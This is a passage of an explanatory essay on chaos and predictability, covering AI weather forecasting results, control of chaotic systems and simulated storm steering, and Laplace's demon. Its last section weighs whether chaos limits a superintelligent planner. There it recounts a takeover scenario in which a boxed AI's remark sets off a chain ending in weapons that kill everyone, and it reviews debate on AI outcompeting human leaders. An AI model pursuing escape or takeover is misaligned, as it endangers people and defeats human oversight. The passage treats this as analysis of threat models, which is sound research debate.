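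Even the winner, MicroDuet, did only slightly better than the long-run odds. *Advancing Subseasonal Forecasting with Machine Learning* (Guan, Mouatadid and colleagues, 2026) reports that it scored 0.06 to 0.07 for rainfall in the first autumn, which means its error was 6 to 7% lower than that of a forecast that always gave the long-run odds of 20%. The physics-based models of all six forecasting centres in the comparison scored below zero.

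More models beat the long-run odds as the year went on. ECMWF's *Advisory Board Meeting #1 Summary of results* (2026) attributes this mainly to new entrants, because the number of established models with positive scores changed little. Skill was particularly high during the 2026 El Niño, so scores from that period may overstate how well the same models perform in an ordinary year.

AI models designed for ten-day forecasts do less well. *Evaluation of medium range machine learning models for sub-seasonal prediction* (2026) found that in the third and fourth weeks these models were about as good as a single run of a physics-based ensemble, but worse than the ensemble's mean. The calculation for single forecasts and ensemble means would suggest this result.

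Antonio and colleagues tested forecasts of whole winters. They ran GenCast from 1 November to the end of February for the years 2004 to 2024, holding the difference between sea temperatures and normal at its first-day value. They then repeated the runs with the real sea temperatures, which no forecaster could have known in advance. The table shows how well both sets of runs, and SEAS5, ECMWF's physics-based seasonal system, correlated with the observed December-to-February average.

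| Quantity and region | GenCast | GenCast with real sea temperatures | SEAS5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature, tropics | 0.62 | 0.88 | 0.74 |
| Temperature, northern middle and high latitudes | 0.25 | 0.51 | 0.28 |
| Pressure, tropics | 0.62 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| Pressure, northern middle and high latitudes | 0.22 | 0.21 | 0.21 |

A correlation of 0.25 means the forecast accounts for only about 6% of the winter-to-winter variation. A perfect ocean forecast would improve the temperature scores, partly because air over the sea takes on the sea's temperature. But it would not help with pressure in the north, where the atmosphere's own chaos probably matters more. GenCast's probabilities were also overconfident compared with SEAS5's.

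### When the statistics change too

A system's long-run statistics are a reliable guide only if they are the same for every starting state. Lorenz called such a system transitive, and called a system with two or more possible climates intransitive. His three equations are intransitive at r = 24.5, where some starting states lead to endless chaos and others settle into steady circulation in one direction or the other. The long-run average of X is 0 in the chaotic case and +7.9 or −7.9 in the steady cases.

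When a chaotic system has several regimes, a forecaster can tell which statistics will apply if the starting state is clearly within the set that leads to one regime. The prediction fails when the start is so close to a boundary that measurement error could put it on either side. Heninger and Johnson (2023), in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, argue that nobody can reliably predict the statistics of a chaotic system that has several regimes or whose statistics change unpredictably, which is too strong for systems with several regimes.

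Lorenz called a system almost intransitive if it switches between regimes that each last a long time. He reported a conjecture that ice ages and the warm periods between them are such regimes. A forecast that no ice age will begin in the next century is almost certainly right, but a simulation or record of one century would show only one regime, so its averages would be a misleading guide to the long run. Lorenz concluded that the easier it is to predict a climate from its present state, the harder it is to work out how it responds to outside conditions.

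Gradual drift makes past statistics unreliable too. In a steadily warming climate, the average of the previous 20 years is about ten years out of date. The AI Weather Quest defines normal weather from the previous 20 years, so a model could gain a little skill just by predicting warmer weather than normal. Forecasters can correct for drift if they know its cause and can predict how that cause will change. Correcting for it is harder when the rules governing the system change unpredictably, as in epidemics.

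At a tipping point, a small change in outside conditions causes a large and lasting shift. In Lorenz's equations, chaos can last forever only while the parameter r is above about 24.06. If r slowly falls below that value, the flow stays chaotic for a while, with much the same averages as before, then settles into steady circulation. The timing and the direction of circulation depend on the exact state, so past averages can't be used to predict when the flow will settle. Raising r slightly doesn't restart the chaos, because steady circulation remains stable against small disturbances until r exceeds about 24.74.

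In a real system, the threshold is usually uncertain. If r fell by 0.01 a year and the forecaster knew the threshold only to within 0.5, the estimated crossing date could be wrong by 50 years in either direction, however precisely the present state was measured.

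## Can a chaotic system be controlled without long-range prediction?

Controllers can use feedback to keep some chaotic systems on a chosen course without forecasting far ahead. They measure the system often and correct each small error before it grows, much as someone can balance a broom on one hand without knowing where it will be a minute later. They need to forecast only until the next correction takes effect. Feedback has worked in lasers, electronic circuits and spacecraft, but for storms it has worked only in simulations.

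### Holding a chaotic population steady

In 1990, Edward Ott, Celso Grebogi and James Yorke published a method for controlling chaotic systems using only very small corrections. A chaotic attractor typically contains infinitely many periodic orbits, or paths that repeat exactly. These orbits are unstable, so the system comes close to one, follows it for a while and then leaves. The controller waits until the state comes near a chosen orbit, then slightly adjusts one of the system's parameters at each step to keep the state near that orbit.

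The method takes advantage of chaos. According to *Control Principles of Complex Networks* (2015), small adjustments to a chaotic system let the controller choose among many different orbits, whereas in a system that has settled into a stable orbit, they can only shift that orbit slightly.

The simplest orbit is a fixed point, a value that repeats at every step. In the logistic map, x → rx(1 − x), the fixed point is 1 − 1/r, or about 0.737 at r = 3.8. If d is a small deviation from it and c is the controller's change to r, the deviation one step later is approximately

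d′ = −1.8d + 0.194c

Without control, the deviation nearly doubles at each step and switches sides. Setting d′ to zero gives the correction that cancels it:

c = 1.8d/0.194 ≈ 9.3d

*Persistence of Li-Yorke chaos in systems with relay* (2017) uses the same rule at r = 3.9. In the example with r = 3.8, suppose the population reaches 0.747, a deviation of 0.01. The controller raises r by about 0.09 for one step, which makes the next value 0.736 instead of 0.718. The deviation is now 0.0008, so the next correction is less than 0.01, and the one after that is close to zero.

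If the controller can't change r by more than 0.09, control can begin only when the population comes within about 0.01 of the fixed point. The uncontrolled population varies between 0.18 and 0.95. If its values were spread evenly over that range, it would be close enough about 2.6% of the time, and the average wait would be about 40 steps. Halving the largest allowed correction would double the wait.

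*Nonlinear feedback for control of chaos* notes that noise sometimes throws the system far from the orbit, and control cannot resume until the system returns. Even so, experimenters have used the method to stabilise a vibrating magnetic ribbon, a laser, a loop of convecting fluid and an oscillating chemical reaction.

### How short can the forecast be?

Suppose the controller can measure the population only to within 0.001. Each correction leaves an error of up to about 0.002, which the controller detects at the next measurement and corrects. The errors therefore never accumulate, and the population can stay near 0.737 indefinitely. Without corrections, the same error would grow a hundredfold in about eight steps.

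Late measurements can make control harmful. If each reading arrived one step late and the controller treated it as current, the deviation would grow about 2.5-fold per step, faster than with no control. *Improved control of delayed measured systems* addresses this kind of problem. A controller with a good model can calculate the present state by forecasting one step ahead from the late reading.

The predictability horizon limits how long a controller can wait between corrections, but not how long control can last. The usual horizon formula gives the longest wait if the tolerance is set to the largest deviation the controller can still correct. With a measurement error of 0.001, a tolerance of 0.01 and errors growing 1.8-fold per step, the limit is 3.9 steps, so the controller has to measure and correct at least every three steps.

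### Reaching distant states with small pushes

A controller can also use chaos to reach a distant state with small pushes, a method called targeting. A push grows just as an error does, so in the logistic map at r = 4, a push of one millionth can move the state across most of its range in about 20 steps. The push takes time to grow, and the controller needs a measurement of the present state accurate enough to predict where the push will lead. Further corrections along the way make targeting easier.

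The ISEE-3 spacecraft used both feedback and targeting. NASA launched it in 1978 to study the solar wind from an orbit around L1, a point about 1.5 million kilometres from Earth towards the Sun. Orbits there are unstable, and a deviation grows by a factor of e in about 23 days. Small engine burns kept ISEE-3 near L1 for about three and a half years, more than 50 times that 23-day period. *Control of chaos in the vicinity of the Earth–Moon L5 Lagrangian point* (2015) applies the Ott–Grebogi–Yorke method to a similar task.

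In 1982, engineers began using ISEE-3's leftover fuel to send it to a comet. They made fifteen burns and flew it past the Moon five times. A slight change in the approach to each flyby greatly altered the path afterwards. The last flyby, about 120 kilometres above the Moon's surface, sent the spacecraft out of the Earth–Moon system. In September 1985, it became the first spacecraft to visit a comet when it crossed the tail of Giacobini–Zinner. The Moon's gravity caused most of the change in course, and the later burns corrected errors left by the earlier ones.

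### Steering simulated storms

In 2002, the meteorologist Ross Hoffman proposed doing the same with the weather. Hoffman, Henderson and Leidner describe the idea as controlling the global weather with "a series of small, precisely calculated perturbations". Hoffman expected the necessary perturbations to shrink as forecasts improved.

Hurricane Iniki struck Hawaii in 1992. In one simulation, according to Time, wind changes of up to 5 miles per hour moved it 60 miles off its course. In *Controlling the Evolution of a Simulated Hurricane Through Optimal Perturbations*, Hoffman, Grassotti and colleagues used a data assimilation method to find the smallest temperature changes that would reduce wind damage six hours later. In their simulation of Iniki, the winds dropped to about the threshold for damage at the sixth hour, then quickly strengthened again. The researchers called the energy required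 "enormous", though halving the simulation's grid spacing reduced it by more than half.

They suggested heating the air with microwaves from a solar power station in space, which might supply 6 gigawatts. Warming all the air within 100 kilometres of a storm's centre by 1°C takes about 3 × 10¹⁷ joules, more than the station would produce in a year and a half. The calculated changes for Iniki also included strong cooling over its centre, which microwaves can't provide.

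Hoffman and colleagues also noted that an earlier intervention can be smaller, but its effect is harder to predict. They suggested either correcting the storm continually or changing the large-scale winds around it several days ahead.

Miyoshi and Sun (2022), in *Control simulation experiment with Lorenz's butterfly attractor*, tested continual correction in Lorenz's three equations. They treated one run as nature and gave the controller only noisy observations of it. The goal was to keep the state in one of the attractor's two lobes. The controller repeated these steps:

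1. Estimate the state from new observations, which arrive every eight time steps.
2. Run three forecasts from slightly different states, each about four circuits of the attractor long.
3. If any forecast switches lobes, compare it with one that doesn't, and use the difference to choose a direction for the push.
4. Push nature slightly in that direction at each of the next seven time steps.

With pushes of 0.05 units, the state stayed in one lobe for 8,000 time steps in 39 of 40 experiments, although each forecast covered only about 300 steps. Pushes of 0.02 succeeded in only two experiments and pushes of 0.5 in 21, so stronger pushes were not always better. Control rarely worked with forecasts shorter than about two and a half circuits, because the effect of a weak push takes time to grow.

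Miyoshi and Sun point out that pushes as small as 3% of the typical observation error can be enough to control the system, but the interventions were less gentle than this suggests. Seven pushes of 0.05 add up to as much as 0.35, about equal to the error in the estimated state, and each push was about 9% of the distance the state moved in a step. *Control simulation experiments of extreme events with the Lorenz-96 model* (Sun, Miyoshi and Richard, 2023) used the same approach to prevent extremes in a larger toy model.

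### Can the whole atmosphere be steered?

RIKEN's *Taming the Butterfly* (2026) describes Miyoshi's argument that control is the reverse of data assimilation, which corrects a model towards the real atmosphere. Interventions push the real atmosphere towards a model run in which, for example, a typhoon does no damage.

Sawada (2026), in *Regional Chaos Synchronization towards controlling high-dimensional open environmental systems*, argues that the comparison shows why nobody can steer the whole atmosphere. Data assimilation makes large changes to the simulated weather all over the globe, which is easy in a computer and impossible in the real air. Sawada therefore considers controlling only a small region for a limited time, which he estimates as

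T ≈ (1/λ) ln[(γ + λ)E_in/(bE_out)]

Here E_in and E_out are the initial differences between the actual and desired weather inside and outside the region. The interventions shrink the inside difference at rate γ, the outside differences grow at rate λ, and b measures how strongly the outside differences spread into the region. Doubling γ adds at most one doubling time, so strengthening the interventions helps little. Choosing a goal that differs from the natural weather only inside the region helps more.

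Sawada checked this in 100 simulations of a two-dimensional version of the flame-front equation. Controls spread across the whole area kept the system on the chosen course if they were dense and strong enough. The same controls in one small region worked only briefly, because errors flowed in from outside.

### What would it take to change a storm?

In *Data-driven Exploration of Tropical Cyclone's Controllability* (2025), Sawada, Minamide and colleagues weakened a simulated cyclone with hourly corrections based on one-hour forecasts. For three days, the controller removed water vapour from the lowest air about 250 kilometres from the storm's centre. Each intervention could cover less than 1,000 square kilometres, compared with about 100,000 for an earlier proposal to cool the sea. But the storm did not weaken when the team restricted the interventions to the smallest areas.

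The team estimates that control would still require removing about 0.5 grams of water vapour per kilogram of air from the lowest 500 metres, or nearly 300,000 tonnes over 1,000 square kilometres. The controller also had hourly observations at every second grid point and used the same model that produced the storm, so there was no model error.

In *Weather Jiu-Jitsu*, Huang, Liu and Lall (2026) report larger effects in the AI weather model Aurora. Disturbances at two or three places seven days before landfall moved Hurricane Sandy's simulated track by about 322 kilometres. Similar disturbances made the 2021 Texas freeze about 10°C less severe, but reduced the moisture carried by an atmospheric river by only about 5%.

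These disturbances changed the air temperature by 7 to 10°C. The researchers designed them to imitate cloud seeding, in which particles such as silver iodide make supercooled droplets freeze, but freezing one gram of water per kilogram of air warms it by only about 0.3°C. Aurora's response to a disturbance may also be unrealistic, because Selz and Craig found that tiny errors grow too slowly in Aurora and other AI models.

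Ueyama, Kawamoto and Kera (2026), in *Guided Diffusion Sampling for Precipitation Forecast Interventions*, show how an optimiser can exploit such faults. They looked for changes in wind and temperature that would reduce rain in GenCast's forecasts of 219 extreme events. A method designed to attack AI models removed almost all the rain without affecting neighbouring areas, which is physically unrealistic. Their own method kept the weather closer to realistic patterns. It reduced the rain less and moved some of it to neighbouring areas.

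### What has anyone done in the real atmosphere?

No field experiment has shown that people can steer or reliably weaken a large storm. In September 1961, an aircraft released silver iodide into Hurricane Esther, and a second aircraft then measured weaker winds near the eyewall. The US government followed with Project Stormfury, which seeded a few more hurricanes but could not confirm the effect. Hurricanes also weaken and strengthen without seeding, and nobody can rerun the same storm unseeded to compare.

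Cloud seeding has worked on a much smaller scale. Huang and colleagues cite a 2017 field experiment that traced silver iodide from its release to the snow it produced on the ground. The experiment shows that people can change a cloud, but not that they can choose how the change will affect a storm days later. Even the "real atmosphere experiment" in *Comparative Analysis of Black-Box Optimization Methods for Weather Intervention Design* (2025) is a simulation based on real conditions. A Japanese research programme aims to make weather control possible by 2050.

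### When can feedback replace prediction?

Feedback can replace long-range prediction if four conditions hold:

- Measurements arrive before errors grow too large to correct.
- The controller's pushes are strong enough and reach every direction in which errors grow.
- A short-range model predicts the effect of each push.
- Nobody else is pushing the system somewhere else.

A variable can be useful for controlling a system even when measuring it alone isn't enough to track the system's state. Miyoshi (2026), in *Harnessing the Butterfly Effect*, notes that pushing only Z can control Lorenz's three-equation system, but observing only Z isn't enough to track its state. One reason is that reversing the signs of X and Y moves the state to the other lobe without changing Z.

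Turbulence fails the first two conditions. To keep the wind in a cubic kilometre of air near the ground always within 10% of the largest eddies' speed of its planned value, a controller would have to correct eddies as small as about a metre roughly every three seconds, according to the growth law for turbulent errors. There are about a billion eddies of that size. Keeping only the largest eddies roughly on course would take far fewer corrections, but they would have to be strong enough to outweigh the constant disturbances from smaller eddies.

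Societies can fail all four conditions. Economic statistics arrive weeks or months late, no policy affects everything that matters, and people change their behaviour when they learn of a policy. Central banks use feedback to control inflation, but a change in interest rates takes a year or more to have its full effect, so they need to forecast at least that far ahead.

Rivals make control harder still, because sensitivity to small pushes helps them as much as it helps the controller. People could also compete to control the weather. Hoffman and colleagues point out that diverting a hurricane from New Orleans might deprive Midwestern farmers of rain. If two groups could steer the storm, each would have to predict the other's next push as well as the weather.

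## Did chaos theory refute Laplace's perfect predictor?

Chaos theory did not refute Laplace's perfect predictor, because that predictor knows the present exactly and chaos can only amplify existing errors. It did show that small errors in our knowledge of the present can produce large errors in forecasts of the distant future. Other arguments against the predictor are that a system may not have an exact state, that it may be impossible for anything inside the universe to predict all of it, and that the laws of nature may leave room for chance.

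### What Laplace claimed

In 1814, the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace described the predictor in *A Philosophical Essay on Probabilities*. He imagined an intelligence that knew every force in nature and the position of everything at one instant, and could analyse all of this. For it, "nothing would be uncertain", and it would see the future as clearly as the past. Later writers called it Laplace's demon.

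The claim assumes that the laws of nature are deterministic, so each state of the universe has only one possible future. It also assumes that the demon knows the present state exactly and can calculate without limit.

Laplace based determinism on the principle that nothing happens without a cause, and pointed to the success of astronomy. Alexis Clairaut had worked out how Jupiter and Saturn would delay Halley's comet, and the comet returned in 1759 within about a month of the date he predicted. Laplace believed that a molecule of air follows a path just as certain as a planet's, and that only our ignorance makes the two seem different.

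He also wrote that the human mind would always remain "infinitely removed" from this intelligence, which is why people need probability. Suppose one of three urns contains only black balls and the other two only white ones. Someone who knows only this would put the chance that a ball from the third urn is black at one in three. Learning that the first urn holds white balls would raise the chance to one in two, and learning that the second does too would make it certain. The urns are the same in each case, so the probability measures what the person knows.

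### Doubts before chaos theory

In 1873, the physicist James Clerk Maxwell distinguished two principles in *Essay for the Eranus Club on Science and Free Will*. The first is that the same causes always have the same effects. Maxwell accepted this but thought it of little use, since exactly the same circumstances never recur. The second is that similar causes have similar effects. Prediction depends on the second principle, which fails in unstable systems, such as a loose rock balanced on a mountainside or a forest that a single spark can set alight.

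Maxwell also asked who was making the predictions, since a human observer has only limited accuracy, and he refused to argue from what God might know. But he thought unstable moments were isolated exceptions, and he counted the larger motions of the Solar System as stable. In a chaotic system, however, errors grow along almost every path, and the planets' orbits turned out to be chaotic.

In 1898, Jacques Hadamard studied geodesics, the straightest possible paths, on surfaces that curve like a saddle at every point. He found that the slightest change in a path's starting direction could completely alter its later course. In 1906, Pierre Duhem illustrated this with a ball rolling on the forehead of a bull whose horns stretch to infinity. The ball might circle the horns forever or escape along one of them, and no one could predict which without a perfectly exact measurement of how it started.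 Duhem concluded that such a calculation would always be useless to a physicist, however good the mathematics.

Henri Poincaré wrote in *Science and Method* (1908) that a difference of a tenth of a degree at one point could decide where a cyclone strikes, and that people would put the result down to chance because they had not noticed the cause.

Many scientists went on treating Newton's laws as a guarantee of predictability. In 1986, the mathematician James Lighthill apologised on behalf of everyone working in mechanics for misleading the public about the determinism of systems that obey those laws. He conceded too much, because such systems are deterministic even when chaos makes them unpredictable.

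### Deterministic but unpredictable

Determinism depends only on a system's laws, while predictability also depends on what the forecaster can measure and calculate. Chaotic systems, as mathematicians define them, are deterministic.

Laplace's demon has no prediction horizon because it starts with no error. In the formula T = (1/λ) ln(Δ/δ), the horizon T grows without limit as the starting error δ shrinks to zero. Any predictor that starts with some error has a finite horizon. By Laskar's rule of thumb, an error in the Earth's position grows tenfold every 10 million years. To predict the position a billion years ahead to within 1% of the distance to the Sun, an astronomer would have to know today's position to about 10⁻⁹¹ metres, far less than the width of an atom.

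Heninger and Johnson present this as a response to Laplace based on chaos theory, and they leave open whether the world is deterministic. Unlimited computing power would not change the result.

Newton's laws do leave the future undetermined in a few cases, which don't depend on chaos. Gisin (2018), in *Indeterminism in Physics, Classical Chaos and Bohmian Mechanics*, mentions head-on collisions of point particles and Norton's dome, a hill with a specially shaped top. The equations allow a ball at rest on the summit to stay there forever or start rolling at any moment. In 1879, Maxwell recommended a book by Joseph Boussinesq that used similar cases to argue that the laws of mechanics allow for free will.

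The strict butterfly effect would create such a gap if it held down to errors of zero size, but in a real fluid viscosity stops it before errors get that small. Norton's dome needs infinite curvature at its summit, which nobody could build out of atoms.

### What is new about chaotic unpredictability?

A system doesn't have to be chaotic to become unpredictable eventually. Del Santo (2020), in *Indeterminism, causality and information*, adapts a simple example from a 1955 essay by the physicist Max Born. A particle bounces without friction between two walls a distance l apart. If its speed is uncertain by Δv, the uncertainty in its position grows steadily and fills the whole space after a time

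t = l/Δv

With walls 1 metre apart and a speed known to within 1 millimetre per second, this takes about 17 minutes. Measuring the speed a thousand times more precisely extends the forecast a thousandfold, to nearly 12 days. In a chaotic system, the same improvement would add only about seven Lyapunov times. Better measurements can extend this horizon without limit, so the example is not a case of the "real butterfly effect" in the strict sense, although Del Santo calls it one.

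Werndl (2009), in *What Are the New Implications of Chaos for Unpredictability?*, uses counterexamples to reject the usual accounts of what chaos adds. Eventual unpredictability also occurs in regular, bounded systems. Exponential error growth also occurs without chaos, as in the rule x → cx, with c greater than 1, which describes a savings account earning interest. The combination of a predictable attractor and unpredictable motion on it isn't common to all chaotic systems, because some have no attractor.

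Werndl's own answer relies on a property called mixing. Let B be an event to predict, such as rain today, and A an observation made n steps earlier. In a mixing system, for any small number ε, the difference

|P(B given A) − P(B)|

is less than ε once n is large enough. A sufficiently old observation therefore makes the event practically no more or less likely.

The digit-shifting map from the start of this account, which drops the first binary digit of x at each step, illustrates this. If we call the weather rainy when x is below one half and sunny otherwise, the first digit determines the weather. Once the measured digits run out, the chance of rain is 50%, the same as with no measurement. The position of Born's particle also becomes unpredictable, but its speed never changes, so an old measurement of the speed stays useful forever.

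Werndl's result applies to real forecasters but not to the demon, because it requires the observation A to have a probability above zero. Any measurement with a margin of error meets that requirement, but the demon knows a single exact state, which has a probability of zero. Mixing also doesn't determine how old an observation must be before it stops helping. A forecaster still needs the error growth rate for that.

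### Does an exact state exist?

Laplace's demon must know the exact state of the universe, and Born doubted that an exact state exists. He argued that saying a length is exactly π centimetres has physical meaning only if someone could distinguish it from every approximation to π, which no instrument can do. Some physicists had doubts about determinism before quantum theory. Del Santo quotes Ludwig Boltzmann's suggestion that the equations for single molecules might describe only averages.

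The usual reply to Born is that a quantity can have an exact value that nobody can measure. *Causation, Realism, Determinism, and Probability*, a thesis on Born's philosophy, attributes to him the more modest conclusion that the success of classical mechanics never justified concluding that the world is deterministic.

Gisin's argument doesn't depend on what people can measure. A typical real number has endless digits with no pattern, so it contains an infinite amount of information. (Numbers such as π are exceptions, because a short program can generate all their digits.) As Émile Borel observed, a single real number could encode the answers to every yes-or-no question that anyone can put into words. But a finite volume seems able to hold only finite information. For an object of radius R and energy E, a result called the Bekenstein bound limits it to

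I ≤ 2πRE/(ħc ln 2) bits

where c is the speed of light. For a 5-gram marble 1.6 centimetres across, this comes to about 10³⁹ bits.

Gisin concludes that the distant digits of a starting state do not exist yet, so the weather becomes truly random once the digit-shifting map has used up the existing digits, even though the rule is deterministic. In *Physics without Determinism* (2019), Del Santo and Gisin develop this into an alternative classical physics in which only a limited number of digits have definite values at any time, and the rest have only tendencies towards 0 or 1.

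In *Should Classical Physics Be Interpreted Indeterministically?*, Kwok (2020) replies that this argument confuses a physical quantity with the number that represents it. A pencil has one length, but the number representing that length changes with the unit of measurement, and none of those numbers is part of the pencil. Determinism requires only that the length be definite, not that its digits physically exist. This reply weakens the argument but doesn't defeat it, because Kwok leaves open whether a perfectly definite length would itself contain infinite information.

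No experiment can settle whether classical physics is deterministic, because Gisin's version makes the same predictions as ordinary classical mechanics. Gisin accepts that adding exact real numbers restores determinism, and he calls the question of determinism in classical physics "not a scientific question". His later *Indeterminism in Physics and Intuitionistic Mathematics* (2020) uses a form of mathematics suited to unfinished numbers, and finds that it always gives the same calculated results as ordinary mathematics.

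The dispute makes no practical difference to forecasting. Quantum uncertainty limits the precision of a pinball's position within a 1-centimetre gap to about 50 binary digits, far below the marble's limit of 10³⁹ bits.

### Can a predictor inside the world predict everything?

In 1950, the philosopher Karl Popper argued that even under classical physics, a calculating machine couldn't fully predict its own future. A complete description of the machine would have to include the description it had just made. Storing that description changes the machine, so its information about itself is always out of date.

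David Wolpert proved more general limits in *Physical limits of inference* (2008). Every device that makes predictions has at least one question it can't reliably answer correctly, and two devices that can be set up independently can't both predict each other perfectly. These limits don't depend on chaos, the laws of physics or the computer's power.

A machine must announce whether a lamp will be on in one minute, and a switch turns the lamp off if the machine announces "on" and on if it announces "off". Every part is deterministic, but any announcement will be wrong. Grunberg and Modigliani's theorem that a public forecast can take people's reactions into account doesn't apply, because the lamp jumps between two states instead of responding smoothly.

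These arguments rule out a machine inside the world that can predict everything, including itself. They don't refute Laplace's demon if it stands outside the universe and leaves it undisturbed. A prediction sealed in an envelope, unconnected to the switch, could be right about the lamp every time. The proofs establish only that some questions are unanswerable, and their examples involve the predictor's own output. They put no limit on forecasts of events that don't respond to the forecast, such as an eclipse or a storm.

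### Does quantum chance defeat the demon?

Standard quantum mechanics gives only the probability that a radioactive atom will decay within the next hour. If nothing else determines the moment of decay, Laplace's first assumption is false, and even exact knowledge of the present would not be enough to predict the future with certainty. Chaos can amplify such microscopic events until they change large ones.

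But quantum experiments don't prove that the world is indeterministic. In Bohmian mechanics, every particle has an exact position and follows a deterministic law, and the theory reproduces the usual quantum probabilities. A particle's motion can depend instantly on distant particles, which Gisin thinks is probably why most physicists reject the theory. In the many-worlds interpretation, the laws are deterministic too, but every possible outcome happens in some branch of the universe.

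Neither Bohmian mechanics nor many-worlds would help a real forecaster. Nobody can measure Bohmian positions precisely enough to beat the quantum probabilities, and in many-worlds nobody can know in advance which outcome they will see. Gisin points out that physicists readily accept exact real numbers in classical physics but reject Bohmian positions, although both make a theory deterministic by adding something inaccessible.

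### Forecasts with a stated horizon

Popper later suggested a stricter test of whether a theory makes the world predictable. Before making a forecast, one should be able to calculate how precise the starting data must be for the forecast to reach a chosen accuracy. In ordinary chaos with a known growth rate, rearranging the horizon formula gives

δ = Δe^(−λT)

A forecaster can use this to decide whether a longer forecast is worth the cost of better measurements. Storm simulations suggest that no achievable precision would be enough to forecast day-to-day weather several weeks ahead. For most economies, nobody knows how fast errors grow, or even whether the formula applies.

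Modern forecasters therefore state how far ahead a forecast is useful and how large an error they accept, and they give probabilities for what remains uncertain. Laplace recommended a similar use of probability for human beings. A 70% chance of rain from an ensemble forecast describes what forecasters know about the atmosphere, just as the odds for the urn described what a person knew about the balls.

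## What do these limits mean for a superintelligent planner?

Chaos would stop even a superintelligent planner from relying on long, exact forecasts of the weather, and probably of people. It would do much less to stop a planner that corrects its course along the way. How much protection chaos offers against such a planner therefore depends on how many of its goals need an exact forecast.

### The argument that chaos caps intelligence

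Heninger and Johnson define a superintelligence as something with unlimited cognitive ability or computing power that still has to obey the laws of physics. Their argument has three steps:

1. Every forecast of a chaotic system starts with some error, so beyond some horizon no intelligence can reliably predict what the system will do.
2. Skill at many tasks depends on planning, and planning requires predicting the results of different choices.
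3. If those results depend on chaotic motion, even the best planner soon reaches a ceiling, and more intelligence brings little further benefit.

AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023), by the same two researchers, compares three games. Almost anyone can play tic-tac-toe perfectly, so a superintelligence could do no better. Chess can be played much better than humans play it, and computers have beaten the best human players since 1997. In pinball, nobody can plan the ball's path through more than a few bounces, however intelligent.

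The argument works best against a story that circulates among people who worry about AI, in which an AI confined to a box makes a remark that slightly changes the listener's tone of voice with the next person they meet. This sets off a chain of events that ends with tiny factories building weapons that kill everyone. AI Impacts calls the story ridiculous because the outcome would depend on something chaotic at some point in the chain. It adds that few people's worries about AI rest on such a plan.

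### Why a limit on forecasts is not a limit on the score

Critics replied that the same argument applies equally to humans, yet humans plan successfully in a chaotic world. Showing that a superintelligence could do little better would require a further premise, that people have already found nearly all the regularities a planner can use. Heninger and Johnson don't claim this, and they accept that performance well above human level is possible on many tasks, so the reply refutes only a stronger conclusion than theirs.

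A more serious weakness of the pinball example is that the limit on forecasting the ball does not limit the score. The 12-bounce limit applies to a ball bouncing between the disks, and good players keep it away from them. They catch the ball with a flipper, then aim it at a ramp that scores points and returns it to the flippers. AI Impacts accepts that an AI could beat people by reacting faster or by avoiding the most chaotic parts of the board. A player willing to cheat could also steer the ball with a magnet.

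Planners outside games also tend to remove chaos. AI Impacts cites the political scientist James C. Scott's observation that planned forests, farms and cities are simpler than unplanned ones. It admits that engineers can sometimes remove chaos from a system.

A low limit on performance in one task is little evidence of a low limit in another. *AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026) points out that people's predictions of protein structures had stalled at about 40% accuracy before AlphaFold, an AI system, reached about 90%. Before then, people could easily have mistaken the stall for a natural limit.

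Even where little can be predicted, a planner competing with people only has to do better than they do. If it had a 52% chance of winning each of 1,000 equal and independent contests, it would have a nearly 90% chance of winning most of them.

### Would human leaders keep up over longer horizons?

Barak and Edelman, in *AI will change the world, but won't take it over* (2022), apply a similar argument to leadership. They imagine one firm run entirely by AI and another with a human chief executive who has AI engineers and advisers. AI could be far better than people at short-term work such as designing a bridge. But for a ten-year strategy, they expect even the most sophisticated forecasts to be no better than simple rules of thumb, so the AI chief executive would have little advantage.

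Barak and Edelman's evidence includes the average scores of Swedish men in army tests of cognitive ability. Doctors scored 7.4, economists 7.0, and lawyers and judges 6.8, compared with 6.4 for members of parliament and 6.2 for mayors. Barak and Edelman infer that intelligence matters less in jobs with longer horizons. AI Impacts replies that leaders may need other qualities, such as charisma, that people trade off against intelligence.

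Chief executives' scores also fit the theory poorly. They rise from 5.8 in firms with 10 to 24 employees to 6.7 in firms with at least 250, almost the same as for lawyers. If running a larger firm takes longer-range decisions, the scores should fall. Differences between people also can't show what a much greater intelligence could do.

Barak and Edelman add that long-range planners are hard to train. Suppose an AI learns by trial and error, and each step has a probability q of leading to a dead end. The chance of reaching a reward after H steps is

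(1 − q)^H

If q is 5%, the chance is 60% after 10 steps but 0.6% after 100, so the AI rarely gets useful feedback on a long plan. Rewards for intermediate steps can reduce this problem. Barak and Edelman don't claim that long-range planners are impossible.

AI Impacts agrees that extra intelligence helps less in chaotic domains. But it points out that finding good rules of thumb also takes skill, and doubts that people with narrow AI tools could compete with a superintelligence.

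### Are people already near the limit in forecasting world events?

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that world events contain a large "irreducible error" and that trained people are already close to the best possible accuracy. They predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people, especially teams, at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, a claim that forecasting contests can test.

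The forecasting site Metaculus regularly compares a team of professional forecasters with a team of the ten best AI systems, or bots. According to Metaculus, 173 bots entered its spring 2026 contest, which had 297 scored questions about events up to May. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, gives the bot team's average score against the professionals, where zero means that they did equally well:

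| Contest | Bot team's score |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.3 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.3 |

The summer difference is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Its p-value of 0.935 implies a standard error of about 3 points, so the result is compatible with a true lead of about 6 points for either side. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot.

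Bots have also caught up with people in the Metaculus Cup, which anyone can enter. People took the first two places in spring 2026 and a bot came third, according to Scott Alexander's July 2026 essay *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, on Astral Codex Ten. Metaculus forecasters then gave a bot a 15% chance of winning the summer Cup. In September 2026, Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reported that an AI had won the Cup for the first time. One win could be luck, and the autumn Cup doesn't end until January 2027.

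On a separate test, ForecastBench, the Forecasting Research Institute found in July that AI systems had probably drawn level with skilled human forecasters. De Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, reports this finding and agrees that the bots are now close, having written a year earlier that they could not compete. (He works with Preseen, a company that makes forecasting bots.)

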